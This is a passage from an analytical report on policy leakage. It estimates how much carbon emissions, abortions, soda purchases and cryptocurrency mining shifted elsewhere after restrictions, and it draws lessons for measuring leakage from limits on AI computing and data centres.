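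The treatment of exports probably makes the estimates too high. Suppose a German mill responds to expensive energy by making the same steel with 20% less carbon, and keeps all its foreign customers. The carbon in German exports falls, and the formula counts the whole fall as leakage, even though no foreign mill has produced more steel. Some firms do seem to have responded this way, since sectors used less energy and more biofuel when energy prices rose, while the fall in the value of their output was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the other hand, the method ignores cheaper fuel abroad, which Misch and Wingender acknowledge would raise the true rate.

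They also disagree with the OECD studies about where leakage happens. They find that a country's exports fall far more than its imports rise, perhaps because foreign buyers switch suppliers more readily than domestic buyers do. If they are right, a study that measures only imports misses most of the leakage through trade.

### Electricity and investment

Emissions trading schemes provide evidence that doesn't come from trade statistics. The 2026 review by Chen and colleagues, cited in the previous section for its survey of forecasts, also pooled studies of what happened after schemes began, excluding those with a medium or high risk of bias.

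| Where researchers looked for leakage | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| US power generation outside the regulated states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions at firms' unregulated sites | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the regulated area | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These effects describe how much something outside the scheme changed, without dividing by the reduction inside it. They are therefore not leakage rates, and the 1.07 for investment doesn't mean 107% leakage.

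The electricity studies mostly concern the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a scheme that caps emissions from power plants in a group of northeastern US states. Some of those plants produced less, and the states imported more electricity, mainly from gas plants just outside the scheme. A coal plant emits roughly 1 ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and an efficient gas plant emits about 0.4. If a gas plant across the border replaces the output of a regulated coal plant, leakage is 100% measured in electricity but about 40% measured in carbon.

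The pooled estimate's confidence interval includes zero, so it is not the clear evidence of leakage that Chen and colleagues take it to be. For coal plants alone, the effect is statistically significant but small, at 0.05. For other plants it is larger but very uncertain. Gas was also getting cheaper at the time, which would have moved generation from coal to gas even without a scheme.

Of the four areas, only investment has a clearly positive overall effect. Firms covered by the European Union's scheme or by China's regional pilot schemes invested more outside them or opened more subsidiaries there. In Europe the effect was stronger in industries that trade a lot and can move easily. In China it appeared within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a ton.

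The number of new subsidiaries is weak evidence of how many tons of carbon leaked, however. A new subsidiary may serve a growing foreign market without replacing any production at home, and the Chinese government was promoting investment abroad through its Belt and Road programme in the same period. One of the European studies found that investment leakage did occur but was small overall.

Results for firms with sites both inside and outside a scheme vary by country. Regulated Chinese firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies, while a study of multinationals in Europe found no such shift. In Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama, leakage was negative because firms also cut emissions at their unregulated sites.

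### Is leakage really small?

Studies of past policies usually find less leakage than simulations do, as Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes. Many people conclude that leakage is a minor problem, but critics reply that past policies were too weak to test that conclusion.

Past carbon prices were low. Teusch and colleagues put the average price for steel and cement plants at $1.40 a ton in early 2015 and $10.90 at the end of 2021, and many plants paid nothing. But the leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home, so a low price doesn't necessarily make it low. If a price ten times higher made both changes ten times larger, the rate would stay the same.

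A low price makes both effects harder to detect. It could also be below the threshold at which firms relocate, since only a high carbon price would justify the large fixed cost of moving a factory. The Chinese pilots are evidence against a high threshold, at least for new investment.

A better reason for doubt is that the European Union for years gave free permits to industries exposed to foreign competition. A steelmaker with free permits can still profit by cutting emissions and selling the permits it no longer needs, but it has less reason to close a plant or to raise prices and lose customers. Free permits can therefore reduce leakage while emissions at home continue to fall. Low leakage rates from that period may be accurate but still a poor guide to a scheme without free permits.

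The European Union is now phasing out free permits and tightening its cap. The OECD's *What to expect from the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* reports simulations in which these reforms cause significant leakage if there is no border charge.

Some researchers have found leakage from the European scheme despite its free permits. Böning, di Nino and Folger conclude in *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* that the scheme reduced emissions within the European Union but led to more carbon-intensive imports. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage through firms' supply chain adaptation* describes similar evidence in individual firms' import records from the 2010s, when the scheme was becoming stricter. Industry-wide averages could miss such changes.

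Leakage can also appear late in trade data, because a company that decides to build its next plant abroad may take years to open it. Investment records show the decision sooner, which may be why Chen and colleagues found a clear effect in investment and almost none in trade. But these records show only that money went abroad, and researchers still have to find out how much production followed.

Trade-based leakage rates can also be too high, because they mostly leave out the spread of cleaner methods abroad and miss foreign governments copying the policy. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) reports early signs that the European border charge is encouraging other countries to price carbon.

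Leakage thus appears to have been low in most manufacturing under the policies of the past two decades. There is much less evidence that it is low for metals, for electricity that crosses state lines, or under a strict policy without free permits.

### Counting computing by user

Climate researchers count a country's emissions in two ways. Territorial emissions are released inside the country, while consumption emissions are released anywhere in the world to make what its residents buy. In *Carbon leakage and international cooperation*, Schroeder and Stracca found that carbon taxes significantly reduced territorial emissions from about the third year, but had no statistically significant effect on consumption emissions. The pattern came from countries more open to trade. This suggests leakage, but the study did not measure emissions in other countries, and cleaner exports would produce the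 same gap.

Computing could have two accounts as well, one by data centre and one by user:

Computing used by residents = computing hosted at home − the part that serves users elsewhere + residents' use of servers elsewhere

Suppose a state caps its data centres, and the computing they host falls from 1,000 megawatts to 900.

| Megawatts | Before the cap | After: residents switch to outside servers | After: outside customers lose service |
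|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted in the state | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Serving users elsewhere | 700 | 700 | 600 |
| Residents' use of servers elsewhere | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Used by residents | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The data-centre account shows a 10% cut in both cases, while the user account shows that residents use as much computing as before. In the middle column, leakage is 100% if the extra outside use requires extra capacity. In the last column, it could be anywhere from zero to more than 100%, depending on whether the outside customers found other servers. To find out, an analyst would need figures for users elsewhere as well as the state's own accounts. Those figures matter most for places whose data centres mainly serve outside customers.

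The computation used to train a model is harder to assign to users. Carbon accounts attribute the emissions from making a car's steel to whoever buys the car, and an analyst could similarly divide training computation among the model's eventual users. But a model still in training has no users, so the account would have to assign the computation to the developer for the time being.

The main obstacle to measuring AI leakage is a lack of data. Customs officers record the type, value and origin of a shipment of steel, so researchers can estimate the carbon emitted in making it. They also record imported AI chips, but a query to a foreign data centre doesn't pass through customs. Statistics on trade in services cover payments, so they miss free chatbots and don't show how much computing a subscription paid for.

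Interstate electricity is a closer parallel to AI than steel is, because customs records cover neither electricity sent between states nor AI services. Researchers found signs of leakage by examining the output of power plants outside the scheme. The equivalent for AI would be the electricity use of data centres in neighbouring states, which would show whether computing had grown there but not whom it served. Bans on cryptocurrency mining provide more direct evidence about computing.

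Carbon leakage rates don't transfer to AI. Steel and cement are expensive to ship, which protects local producers even when their costs rise. Sending a query to another country costs almost nothing, so users can switch to foreign servers much more easily than builders can switch to foreign cement, provided those servers have spare capacity.

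## Travel to avoid health restrictions

When a patient crosses a state line for an abortion, the clinic usually knows where the patient lives, so researchers can count activity in both the states that restrict it and the states that receive it. This is rarely possible for carbon or computing. In June 2022, the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision allowed states to ban abortion, and 13 states were enforcing near-total bans by the end of that year. Researchers can measure how much activity moved without judging whether the bans are right.

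### Counting by residence and by place of care

Most figures on travel come from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights. For its Monthly Abortion Provision Study, it collects counts from a sample of providers. A statistical model combines these counts with the past caseload of every known provider to estimate a total for each state, with a margin of error. The study covers abortions that US clinicians provide, in person or by prescribing pills remotely. It leaves out pills from foreign websites and community networks, and pills that people order in case they need them later.

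In 2020, before the bans, 81,000 people travelled to another state for an abortion. The number reached nearly 170,000 in 2023, then fell to 155,000 in 2024 and 142,000 in 2025. These totals include people who travel between states without bans, so the rise since 2020 is only a rough guide to leakage. The Guttmacher Institute also separately counts people travelling from states with total bans, who numbered 62,000 in 2025, compared with 19,000 to 25,000 a year between 2013 and 2020.

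Abortions can be counted by place of care or by the patient's state of residence, which includes abortions obtained in other states. Florida's ban on abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy took effect in May 2024. Baden, DoCampo and Stoskopf-Ehrlich, in *States Without Total Abortion Bans See Declines in Clinician-Provided Abortions* (2025), estimate that Florida had 12,090 fewer abortions in the first half of 2025 than in the first half of 2024. About 2,000 of that drop came from having fewer patients from other states. Treating the whole drop as a decline among Florida residents would overstate their decline by about a fifth.

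In a receiving state, residence data help separate leakage from a general rise in demand. 2 Minute Medicine's *A landmark court ruling was associated with increased travel across state borders* (2026) summarises a study of 79,433 abortions in North Carolina in the year before and the year after *Dobbs*. Abortions among out-of-state patients rose by 37.5 a day. The change among residents, 2.6 a day, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If something unrelated to the bans, such as cheaper care, had caused the rise, residents' numbers would probably have risen too.

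People who travel for a service can also affect the residents who use it. *Abortion Changes Among Residents of an Abortion Rights Protective State* found that out-of-state patients' share of abortions in Colorado grew from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2023. After Texas restricted abortion in 2021, second-trimester procedures among Colorado residents rose by 83%, while first-trimester procedures rose by 11%. Longer waits at busier clinics could explain this pattern, but the comparison can't rule out other causes.

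The other national count, #WeCount, records only where care takes place, so it can't measure travel. It assigns mailed pills to the state where they arrive. Axios' *Post-Dobbs abortions on the rise in Texas* (2025) used #WeCount data to report that Texas had more abortions per month at the end of 2024 than just before *Dobbs*, despite its near-total ban. The comparison is accurate but doesn't measure the ban's effect. #WeCount began in April 2022, when an earlier Texas law already prohibited most abortions, so the pre-*Dobbs* figure was already low. The late-2024 figure includes an average of 3,427 abortions a month with pills from clinicians in other states.

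The restricting state's own records are a poor measure of travel. Texas Health and Human Services' *2020 Induced Terminations of Pregnancy for Texas Residents* lists 1,226 abortions outside Texas. Researchers who collected data directly from clinics counted 2,547 in the 12 months from September 2020. Texas depends on other states to report these abortions, and only some do, according to *Abortion Reporting*, a series from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, a research group that opposes abortion.

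Counts by residence also miss people who move to another state, because a Texan who moves to Colorado is then counted as a Coloradan. *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?* (Dench, Lifchez and colleagues, 2025) uses postal change-of-address records to estimate that 13 states were together losing about 36,000 residents a quarter because of total bans by mid-2023. The estimate includes people of all ages and both sexes, so few of them would have sought an abortion in any given year. The records also omit people who never file a change of address, and they don't show where each person went.

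### A leakage rate for Texas

In September 2021, a Texas law known as SB 8 began prohibiting abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. A total ban replaced it in August 2022. White, Sierra and colleagues, in *Association of Texas' 2021 Ban on Abortion in Early Pregnancy* (2022), collected abortion counts from 50 facilities inside and outside the state. Between August and September 2021, abortions in Texas fell by 3,282 and Texans' abortions elsewhere rose by 1,110, a leakage rate of 0.34.

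That rate depends heavily on the baseline. August 2021 was about a fifth busier than the average month of the preceding year, perhaps because patients hurried to get appointments before the law took effect. Measured against that yearly average instead, the rate for September is 0.46. Over the first six months it was 0.54, which suggests that people needed time to find clinics elsewhere and arrange the trip. An estimate from the first few weeks after a rule takes effect may therefore be too low.

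The total ban cut abortions at Texas clinics to 78 in 2024, according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute. The reduction in Texas was therefore about 55,000 a year. But in the summer of 2023, Texans gained an alternative to travel when clinicians in states such as Massachusetts and New York began prescribing abortion pills by video, phone or online form and mailing them to states with bans. "Shield laws" in the clinicians' own states protect them from prosecution and lawsuits elsewhere. The Guttmacher Institute published figures for both travel and mailed pills in July 2026.

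| Abortions among Texas residents | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Texas clinics | 55,018 | almost none | almost none |
| In other states | 2,547 | 34,000 | 23,000 |
| With pills mailed by US clinicians elsewhere | none recorded | 12,400 | 42,000 |
| Leakage rate, travel only | | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Leakage rate, travel and remote care | | 0.80 | 1.14 |

In 2023, travel was about 31,500 above the baseline, and dividing that by 55,000 gives a leakage rate of 0.57. Adding the 12,400 remote prescriptions raises the rate to 0.80. An analyst who tracked only travel would have concluded that leakage fell by a third between 2023 and 2025, even though the combined rate was rising.

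The cost of each route helps explain the switch. *The Road Not Taken* (Myers, Dench and Pineda-Torres, 2025) cites a median price of $150 for pills from an online clinic in 2023, compared with $600 for pills from a physical one. Travel adds to the cost of using a physical clinic. *How State Bans Increase Costs and Delay Abortion Care* (Colliver, 2025) describes a survey of 855 people from 14 states with bans. After the bans, the average journey time rose from 2.8 hours to 11.3, and travel costs rose from $179 to $372. The share of abortions in the second trimester rose from 8% to 17%, a delay that doesn't show up in a count that gives every abortion equal weight.

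Mailed pills belong in the leakage rate only if the analyst counts them where the clinician works. The table lists them that way, as activity that rose outside Texas. Guttmacher counts them where the patient receives them, which makes them evasion within Texas and shrinks the 2025 reduction at home from 55,000 to 13,000. With travel up by 20,500, the leakage rate becomes 1.6. Both methods give a net increase of about 7,500 abortions, but the rate is much higher under Guttmacher's because the denominator is smaller.

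The 2025 rate for Texas is probably above 1 because the baseline is out of date, not because the ban increased abortions, as a rate above 1 would normally imply. Myers and colleagues report that abortions among residents of states that protected abortion rights rose by 20% between 2020 and 2023. If abortions among Texas residents would have grown as much without the ban, the rate falls from 1.14 to 0.94 for 2025 and from 0.80 to 0.66 for 2023. The 20% correction could also be wrong, since *Dobbs* prompted donors and clinics to expand access across the country, and part of the growth in the protective states may therefore be a result of the bans.

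Some of the recorded growth in remote care also comes from a change in what was counted. Aid Access, a large provider, used to work with European doctors and mail pills to states with bans from a pharmacy in India, and US counts left those pills out. In June 2023 it switched to US clinicians, so some pills that Texans had already been getting entered the data for the first time. The 2023 figure of 12,400 also covers only about half a year, so the rise to 42,000 overstates the growth. The Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026) warns that some people who receive pills never take them. If a tenth of the Texans who received pills in 2025 didn't use them, the rate would be 1.06 instead of 1.14.

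### Distance, appointments and births

Travel counts and prescription records do not show how many people gave up on getting an abortion, so researchers look at births. Myers and colleagues used birth certificates, which record where the mother lives, to study births from 2021 to 2023 in every county of the contiguous United States.

Myers and colleagues measured two obstacles to getting an abortion. The first was the driving distance from each county's population center to the nearest open clinic. In states with bans, the average rose from 46 miles in March 2022 to 310 miles in December. The second was the share of clinics in the nearest city that could not see a patient within two weeks. To measure it, callers posing as patients phoned every publicly listed clinic and asked for the next appointment. In December 2022, both clinics in Wichita, Kansas, were full, so every county whose nearest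 clinics were in Wichita scored 1. In Tallahassee, Florida, one clinic had an opening in 8 days and the other in 34, for a score of 0.5.

They compared how births changed across counties with different changes in access, allowing half a year between the change and its effect on births. For a county that had a clinic 50 miles away before the ban, the estimates are as follows:

| Effect of a total ban when the nearest clinic is | Increase in births |
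|---|---|
| Still 50 miles away | 1.0% |
| 150 miles away | 1.8% |
| 250 miles away | 2.5% |
| 300 miles away | 2.8% |
| 300 miles away, with no appointment within two weeks | 3.2% |

The 1.0% in the first row is surprising, because the nearest clinic was no farther away than before. Missouri had many such counties. Its only clinic was in St. Louis, near the border with Illinois, and when that clinic stopped providing abortions, the next one was about 10 miles farther. Myers and colleagues attribute the effect to confusion about the law, misinformation and practical difficulties. A restriction can therefore reduce an activity even among people who have an equally close alternative.

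The effect grows with distance, but each extra mile matters less than the one before. This gradient is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of states with and without bans, because *Dobbs* changed access everywhere and left no unaffected state to serve as a clean comparison. Myers and colleagues therefore also compared counties within the same state, which had the same ban but different increases in distance, and found a similar gradient. The result for appointments is weaker, because the effect of full clinics fell by half and was no longer statistically significant in the within-state comparison.

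Births are a useful check on the travel figures because they don't depend on clinics' reports or on where an abortion took place. Patient surveys can't provide this check because they miss people who never sought an abortion, who are probably the most likely to have given birth. In the survey that Colliver describes, 81% of people travelled to another state after the ban and only 3% carried the pregnancy to term, but everyone surveyed had contacted a clinic or a call centre.

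Texas illustrates the check. *US Abortion Bans and Fertility* (2025) compared births through 2023 with the number that earlier trends would predict. The Washington Times (2025) gives its estimate for Texas as 2.3% above expectation, or roughly 9,000 extra births in a state with about 390,000 a year. Most babies born in 2023 were conceived before US clinicians started mailing pills to Texas, so travel is the relevant comparison. In 2023, Texans had about 23,500 fewer abortions at clinics, in any state, than before SB 8. Earlier research by Myers suggests that about three-quarters of people who can't reach a clinic go on to give birth. The travel count therefore implies nearly 18,000 extra births, about twice the estimate from birth records.

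Pills from abroad are an obvious possible explanation for the difference, since they prevent births but US abortion counts leave them out. People may also have taken more care to avoid pregnancy once abortion was harder to get. The calculation is too rough to separate these explanations, and the three-quarters figure comes from 2009 to 2020, when pills were harder to obtain. Still, the calculation suggests that measuring travel alone understated leakage even before remote prescribing became common.

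Births can also show whether remote care reached people who would otherwise have gone without an abortion. Myers and colleagues estimate that bans raised births by 1.9% in 2023 and 1.8% in 2024, so the effect hardly changed as remote prescribing spread. They conclude that remote prescribing mainly helped people who would have travelled anyway. That conclusion may not hold for long. The 2024 estimate has a wide margin of error, and births that year reflect access only until about mid-2024. Between 2023 and 2025, remote care for Texans rose by almost 30,000 while travel fell by 11,000, so most of the new prescriptions did not replace a recorded trip. If those prescriptions prevented births instead of replacing foreign pills, the bans' effect on births should have started to shrink by 2025.

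### Shopping across the border for soft drinks

Sweetened drinks are cheap, bought often and easy to buy outside a city that taxes them. In January 2017 Philadelphia began taxing them at 1.5 cents per ounce. *Association of a Beverage Tax on Sugar-Sweetened and Artificially Sweetened Beverages* (2019) compared sales at large chain stores before and after the tax. Sales in the city fell by 1.26 billion ounces, or 51%, while sales in the Pennsylvania postal areas next to it rose by 308 million ounces, a leakage rate of 0.24. Sales in Baltimore, which had no such tax, barely changed, so a wider slump in demand can't explain the result.

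Seiler, Tuchman and Yao (2021), in *The Impact of Soda Taxes*, studied the same tax with other data and found about twice as much leakage. They estimated that sales in the city fell by 46%, but that cross-border shopping reduced the net fall to 22%, which implies a leakage rate of 0.52. The two studies' estimates of the fall in the city are fairly close, but their estimates of the increase elsewhere differ. One likely reason is that the first study counted only sales in adjoining areas of Pennsylvania. Philadelphia also borders New Jersey, and some shoppers may have gone beyond the nearest suburbs.

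Distance also matters for soda taxes, but over a much shorter range than for abortion, for which people will drive hundreds of miles. *A causal framework for evaluating drivers of policy effect heterogeneity using difference-in-differences* found that access to untaxed shops influenced the effect of Philadelphia's tax up to about four miles from the border. Avoiding the tax saves only a dollar or so on a large bottle, so people won't travel as far to do it.

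This short range makes cross-border shopping hard to measure. *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases* looked at drinks taxes in five US cities and found no significant change in sales in neighbouring areas (−2.4%, 95% confidence interval −12.8% to 8.1%). But those areas were whole three-digit postal zones, which can extend far beyond four miles, so a large increase in sales at shops near the border could go undetected in a zone's total. The amount of cross-border shopping may also differ between cities. *Investigation of spillover effects of a sugar-sweetened beverage tax on beverage purchasing* (2026) reports that earlier studies found moderate cross-border shopping around Philadelphia and Oakland but none in the areas bordering Seattle.

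### What transfers to AI

Part of the method applies directly to AI. In both health cases, leakage depends on the burden of crossing the border relative to what people gain, and researchers learned most by comparing people who faced the same rule but different burdens. For a limit on data centres, the burden might be the time a developer needs to secure land and power in another state. For a limit on renting AI chips, it might be the price difference between home and foreign providers. Spare computing capacity is a close equivalent of appointment availability, because a foreign cloud provider with no free chips, like a fully booked clinic, cannot take new customers.

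People don't have to travel to use software, however. A Texan in El Paso lives near clinics in New Mexico and one in Houston does not, but both can reach a server in Virginia or Finland equally easily. Without the variation between counties on which Myers and colleagues relied, researchers would have to find other differences in how easily people can get access, such as whether they can pay a foreign company or know how to get around a block on a chatbot. These differences are harder to measure than miles, and they often correlate with how much a person already wants to use AI. For example, someone who knows how to disguise their location may also be a heavier user.

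Remote prescribing is therefore a better guide to AI services than travel. Once clinicians could mail pills at a quarter of the clinic price, that route overtook travel among Texans within about two years. AI companies can serve distant users from the start, without new laws or a supply of pills, so any shift could be faster. But births rose 1.0% even where distance did not change, so leakage may be incomplete even when an alternative is close. Some people stop because they are unsure what the law allows, and companies with lawyers and auditors may be more cautious than individuals.

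Counting by residence requires someone to record where users live. Clinics ask patients for an address and have little reason to doubt the answer. An AI company can use billing addresses and network locations, but free services may not collect billing addresses, and users who are avoiding a restriction have a reason to hide their location. A government could ask companies for totals by state without collecting anyone's name, as the abortion studies do. These totals would still omit people who download a model and run it on their own machines, much as Guttmacher's counts omit pills from foreign websites.

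An independent measure of the final outcome is the hardest part of abortion research to reproduce for AI. Nearly every birth in the United States is recorded on a certificate that lists the mother's county, whether or not anyone recorded an attempt to get an abortion. AI has no comparable register. To study a limit on training, researchers could track the capabilities of released models, though companies keep some of their strongest models private. To study a ban on a coding assistant, they could track changes in how much software local programmers publish. Many things besides the rule affect both measures.

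Abortion trips are also easier to add up than training runs, because each abortion serves one patient, while a single model trained abroad can serve everyone in the restricting state.

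## Where computing went after mining bans and data-centre freezes

In May 2021 the Chinese government banned cryptocurrency mining, and by July reported activity in China's mining industry, then the largest in the world, had fallen to zero. Mining is a simple kind of computing in which machines solve a puzzle by trial and error. The first miner to solve it adds the next batch of transactions to a currency's shared record and earns new coins. Miners need little besides cheap electricity, so they can work almost anywhere. Researchers can therefore use the ban to estimate leakage for computing directly, rather than borrowing a figure from steel or medical care.

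### China's mining ban

George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, combined three kinds of data. Mining locations came from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which works with mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. The pools see the internet address each member connects from, but they cover only 32% to 38% of Bitcoin mining. The researchers used the locations only to sort places into mining and non-mining areas, so moderate errors matter little. Customs records from China and the United States showed where mining equipment went. Monthly electricity data covered Chinese provinces and US states from January 2018 to July 2023.

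Before the ban, China did more than half of the world's Bitcoin mining, about 90% of it in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan. George and colleagues compared electricity use in these four provinces with use in the other 27, before and after May 2021. They adjusted for weather, for each province's seasonal pattern and existing trend, and for anything that affected all provinces in the same month, such as the price of Bitcoin.

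Electricity use fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month, or about 5%, in the average mining province. Across the four mining provinces, it fell by 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of China's consumption. That total is plausible because it comes to 56 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and engineering estimates put Bitcoin's worldwide use close to that of the Netherlands, which consumes a little over 100 TWh a year.

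The estimate is imprecise, however. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2,500 GWh per province to a rise of about 140 GWh. A related method, which gives more weight to the provinces that best match the mining ones, gives a fall of 1,039 GWh with a smaller margin of error.

The fall in electricity use also varied by region, from 2,867 GWh a month in Inner Mongolia and 1,738 in Yunnan to only 444 in Xinjiang. Use did not fall at all in Sichuan, even though Sichuan and Yunnan together hosted 63% of Chinese mining in the rainy season. George and colleagues suggest that some of Sichuan's miners kept operating in secret, drawing power from small off-grid dams. The overall result barely changed when they accounted for pandemic lockdowns, a weaker local economy or official warnings about energy targets.

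Customs records show that some of the industry moved to the United States. Chinese exports of mining equipment to the United States rose by $33.8 million a month relative to exports of similar products. US imports of mining machines from all countries rose by 58% relative to comparable goods and peaked several months after China's ban. Imports from countries other than China rose too, which would not have happened if Chinese owners had only been clearing out idle machines. American miners had a reason to expand, because Bitcoin issues the same number of new coins however many machines compete, so each machine still running earned more once the Chinese machines shut down.

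Electricity use then rose by an average of 416 GWh a month in each of the five US mining states (Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California), or 2,078 GWh a month in total. The increase came from commercial and industrial customers, not households. Old coal plants in these states ran for almost two hours more per day, while similar plants in other states were winding down.

### The leakage rate from the ban

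To make the estimates for China and the United States comparable, George and colleagues used a single regression covering 31 Chinese provinces and 48 US states. They report that monthly electricity consumption fell by 1,692 GWh in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 GWh in each US mining state. With four mining provinces and five mining states, leakage is (5 × 419) / (4 × 1,692), or 31%. The same calculation for electricity generated from fossil fuels gives 37%.

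Both percentages appear too low because of a misreading of the regression. The coefficient of 419 is the change in mining areas of either country. The coefficient of −1,692 is the additional change in Chinese mining areas, so the full change in a Chinese mining province is their sum, −1,273. As expected, this is close to the 1,170 GWh fall the researchers found when they studied China alone. For fossil generation the sum is −995, close to the separate estimate of −953.

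| Leakage rate | Electricity use | Fossil generation |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 31% | 37% |
| Same regression, with the two coefficients added | 41% | 54% |
| Separate estimates for China and the US | 44% | 54% |

Leakage is higher when measured by fossil generation because fossil fuels supplied nearly all the extra electricity in America but accounted for about four-fifths of the reduction in China. In the terms of the first section, if harm is measured by fossil generation, a megawatt-hour of mining did about 1.2 times as much harm after it moved.

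These rates could be lower if California's mining is overstated. The state accounts for 759 of the 2,078 GWh, more than a third of the US increase, yet George and colleagues found no press reports of large mining sites there. They suspect that some of its apparent mining reflects proxy servers, which disguise a user's location. When they reclassify California as a non-mining state, the increase is 313 GWh in each of the other four states. Together, those increases equal 27% of the 4,679 GWh fall in China. This leakage rate is still slightly above the highest average from the studies of carbon leakage through trade.

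The calculation includes only China and the United States, and adding Kazakhstan and Russia would raise the rate. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) used the Cambridge data to track each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the end of April to the end of August 2021. The US share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%.

Much of that rise occurred because the world total shrank. When Chinese machines shut down, other countries' shares went up even if they added no machines. World hashrate, the number of guesses that all machines make per second, fell by 38% in June and then rose 20% over the next two months, leaving it at about three-quarters of its former level. Adjusted for this drop, the combined increase in mining in Kazakhstan and Russia was about 70% of the increase in the United States. If their miners used as much electricity per guess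 as US miners, including them would raise the leakage rate from 41% to about 70%.

That figure rests on one early snapshot. Over the months to January 2022, George and colleagues found no clear increase in hashrate in the other main mining countries as a group, but they had no monthly data on electricity consumption in Kazakhstan or Russia to check this against. The location data are also not fully reliable. Ireland and Germany appeared to host 9% of the world's mining in August 2021, but Rauchs attributes this mainly to miners routing their connections through those countries, and some of those miners may never have left China.

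The ban therefore reduced global electricity use for mining, at least for the two years the study covers, but much of the mining reappeared elsewhere. A leakage rate between about 30% and 70% fits the evidence better than any single number.

### Ethereum's switch

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining on its network on September 15, 2022, switching to a system that uses an estimated 99.95% less energy. No government ordered the switch, but it affected miners much like a ban on one use of their equipment. Miners used graphics processors (GPUs), which can also run games or AI models, so the switch is a test of whether owners move their hardware to other uses when one is cut off.

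George and colleagues measured mining activity on other currencies just before and after the switch. Ethereum lost about 830 terahashes per second (a terahash is a trillion guesses). Five other currencies gained a total of 245, offsetting about 30% of the loss. Bitcoin mining, which requires chips built for that one task, hardly changed, so a general surge in mining can't explain their gain.

The researchers call the 30% a rough approximation, because a guess on one currency can take more work than a guess on another. Litecoin and Dogecoin account for 60 of the 245 terahashes, and miners of those currencies mostly use specialised machines, not GPUs. The cleanest comparison is with Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with nearly the same puzzle, which gained 140 terahashes, or 17% of what Ethereum lost. However, the researchers counted only the immediate move to other currencies, so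 a GPU later sold to a gamer or an AI company would not appear.

They also estimated that US electricity use fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GWh per hour at the switch. Ethereum alone could not have caused a drop this large. Even the lower figure amounts to about 60 terawatt-hours a year in the United States, while the paper compares Ethereum's worldwide energy use to that of Paraguay or Ghana, each of which consumes well under 30 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Something else, perhaps the end of summer, must have contributed despite the adjustments for weather. The 30% figure comes from hashrates, so it does not depend on this estimate.

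### From mining to AI

George and colleagues give reasons for and against applying their results to AI. Bitcoin mining and AI both use a great deal of electricity around the clock and gather where it is cheap and reliable. Cloud companies can also send work to a data centre in another country without moving any equipment. But many miners keep their machines in container-sized units that they can ship, whereas an AI data centre depends on fixed cooling systems and fibre-optic lines. AI chips also have more alternative uses than Bitcoin machines. They therefore expect AI companies to relocate less than miners and to redeploy their hardware more.

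Leakage also depends on the type of rule. China's mining ban shut down existing machines, which their owners had to move, sell or scrap. A freeze on new data centres leaves existing chips where they are, and developers only have to change their plans and build elsewhere. That is much easier than moving a working data centre, so the fixed equipment that ties such a centre to its site may do little to limit leakage from a freeze.

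Bitcoin's fixed payout also gives miners elsewhere an unusually strong incentive to replace capacity that shuts down, because the remaining miners each earn more. AI developers abroad don't automatically earn more when a competitor's data centre fails to open, though they may if computing becomes scarcer and its price rises.

### Singapore's freeze and Johor's growth

Singapore stopped allowing new data centres in 2019 because of concern about their energy use and emissions. It lifted the freeze in 2022 but required new sites to meet strict efficiency standards and show a path to fully renewable power. In the meantime, developers looked to Johor, a neighbouring Malaysian state with cheaper land and electricity. Johor had little data-centre capacity in 2019 and has since become one of the main places in Southeast Asia to build it.

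Singapore's data-centre freeze looks like a clear case of leakage, and people in the industry describe it in those terms. *Green FinTech and Data Centres in Singapore* (Chow, Lai and Liu, 2023) draws on interviews with 31 of them and a workshop with 60 participants. As of 2021, Singapore had 93 data centres with a combined capacity of more than 1,000 megawatts. The freeze squeezed an already tight market and raised costs for operators and their customers.

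Customers with sensitive data, or with services that must respond very quickly, mostly stayed in Singapore and paid more. Interviewees expected storage, video streaming, social media and cryptocurrency mining to spill over to Johor or to Batam, a nearby Indonesian island. They expected AI to stay in Singapore, which may hold for answering users' queries, but training a model does not require a fast connection to customers. They also named obstacles to moving, including weak infrastructure, a shortage of skilled staff and corruption.

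The interviews are good evidence that some activity moved, and why, but they do not show how many megawatts moved. Johor's total growth does not show this either. Suppose the freeze stopped Singapore from adding 300 megawatts and Johor went on to add 1,500. Dividing 1,500 by 300 gives a leakage rate of 5, which would mean that the freeze caused five times as much construction as it prevented. More likely, most of Johor's growth had other causes.

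Demand for AI computing took off after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when Singapore had already lifted its data-centre freeze. Singapore is short of land and has few sources of renewable energy, so it could not have absorbed that demand under any policy. Some of Johor's customers serve Malaysia or the wider region and would never have chosen Singapore. Chow and colleagues' interviewees thought data centres would probably spread across Southeast Asia as more countries required companies to store data locally.

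A better test would compare Johor with parts of Malaysia that have similar land and power costs but are farther from Singapore. If Johor grew no faster than they did, leakage to Johor was probably small. Faster growth would be consistent with leakage but would not prove it, because Johor also benefits from Singapore's undersea cables and customers. Even an accurate estimate for Johor would miss projects that went to Batam or a more distant country.

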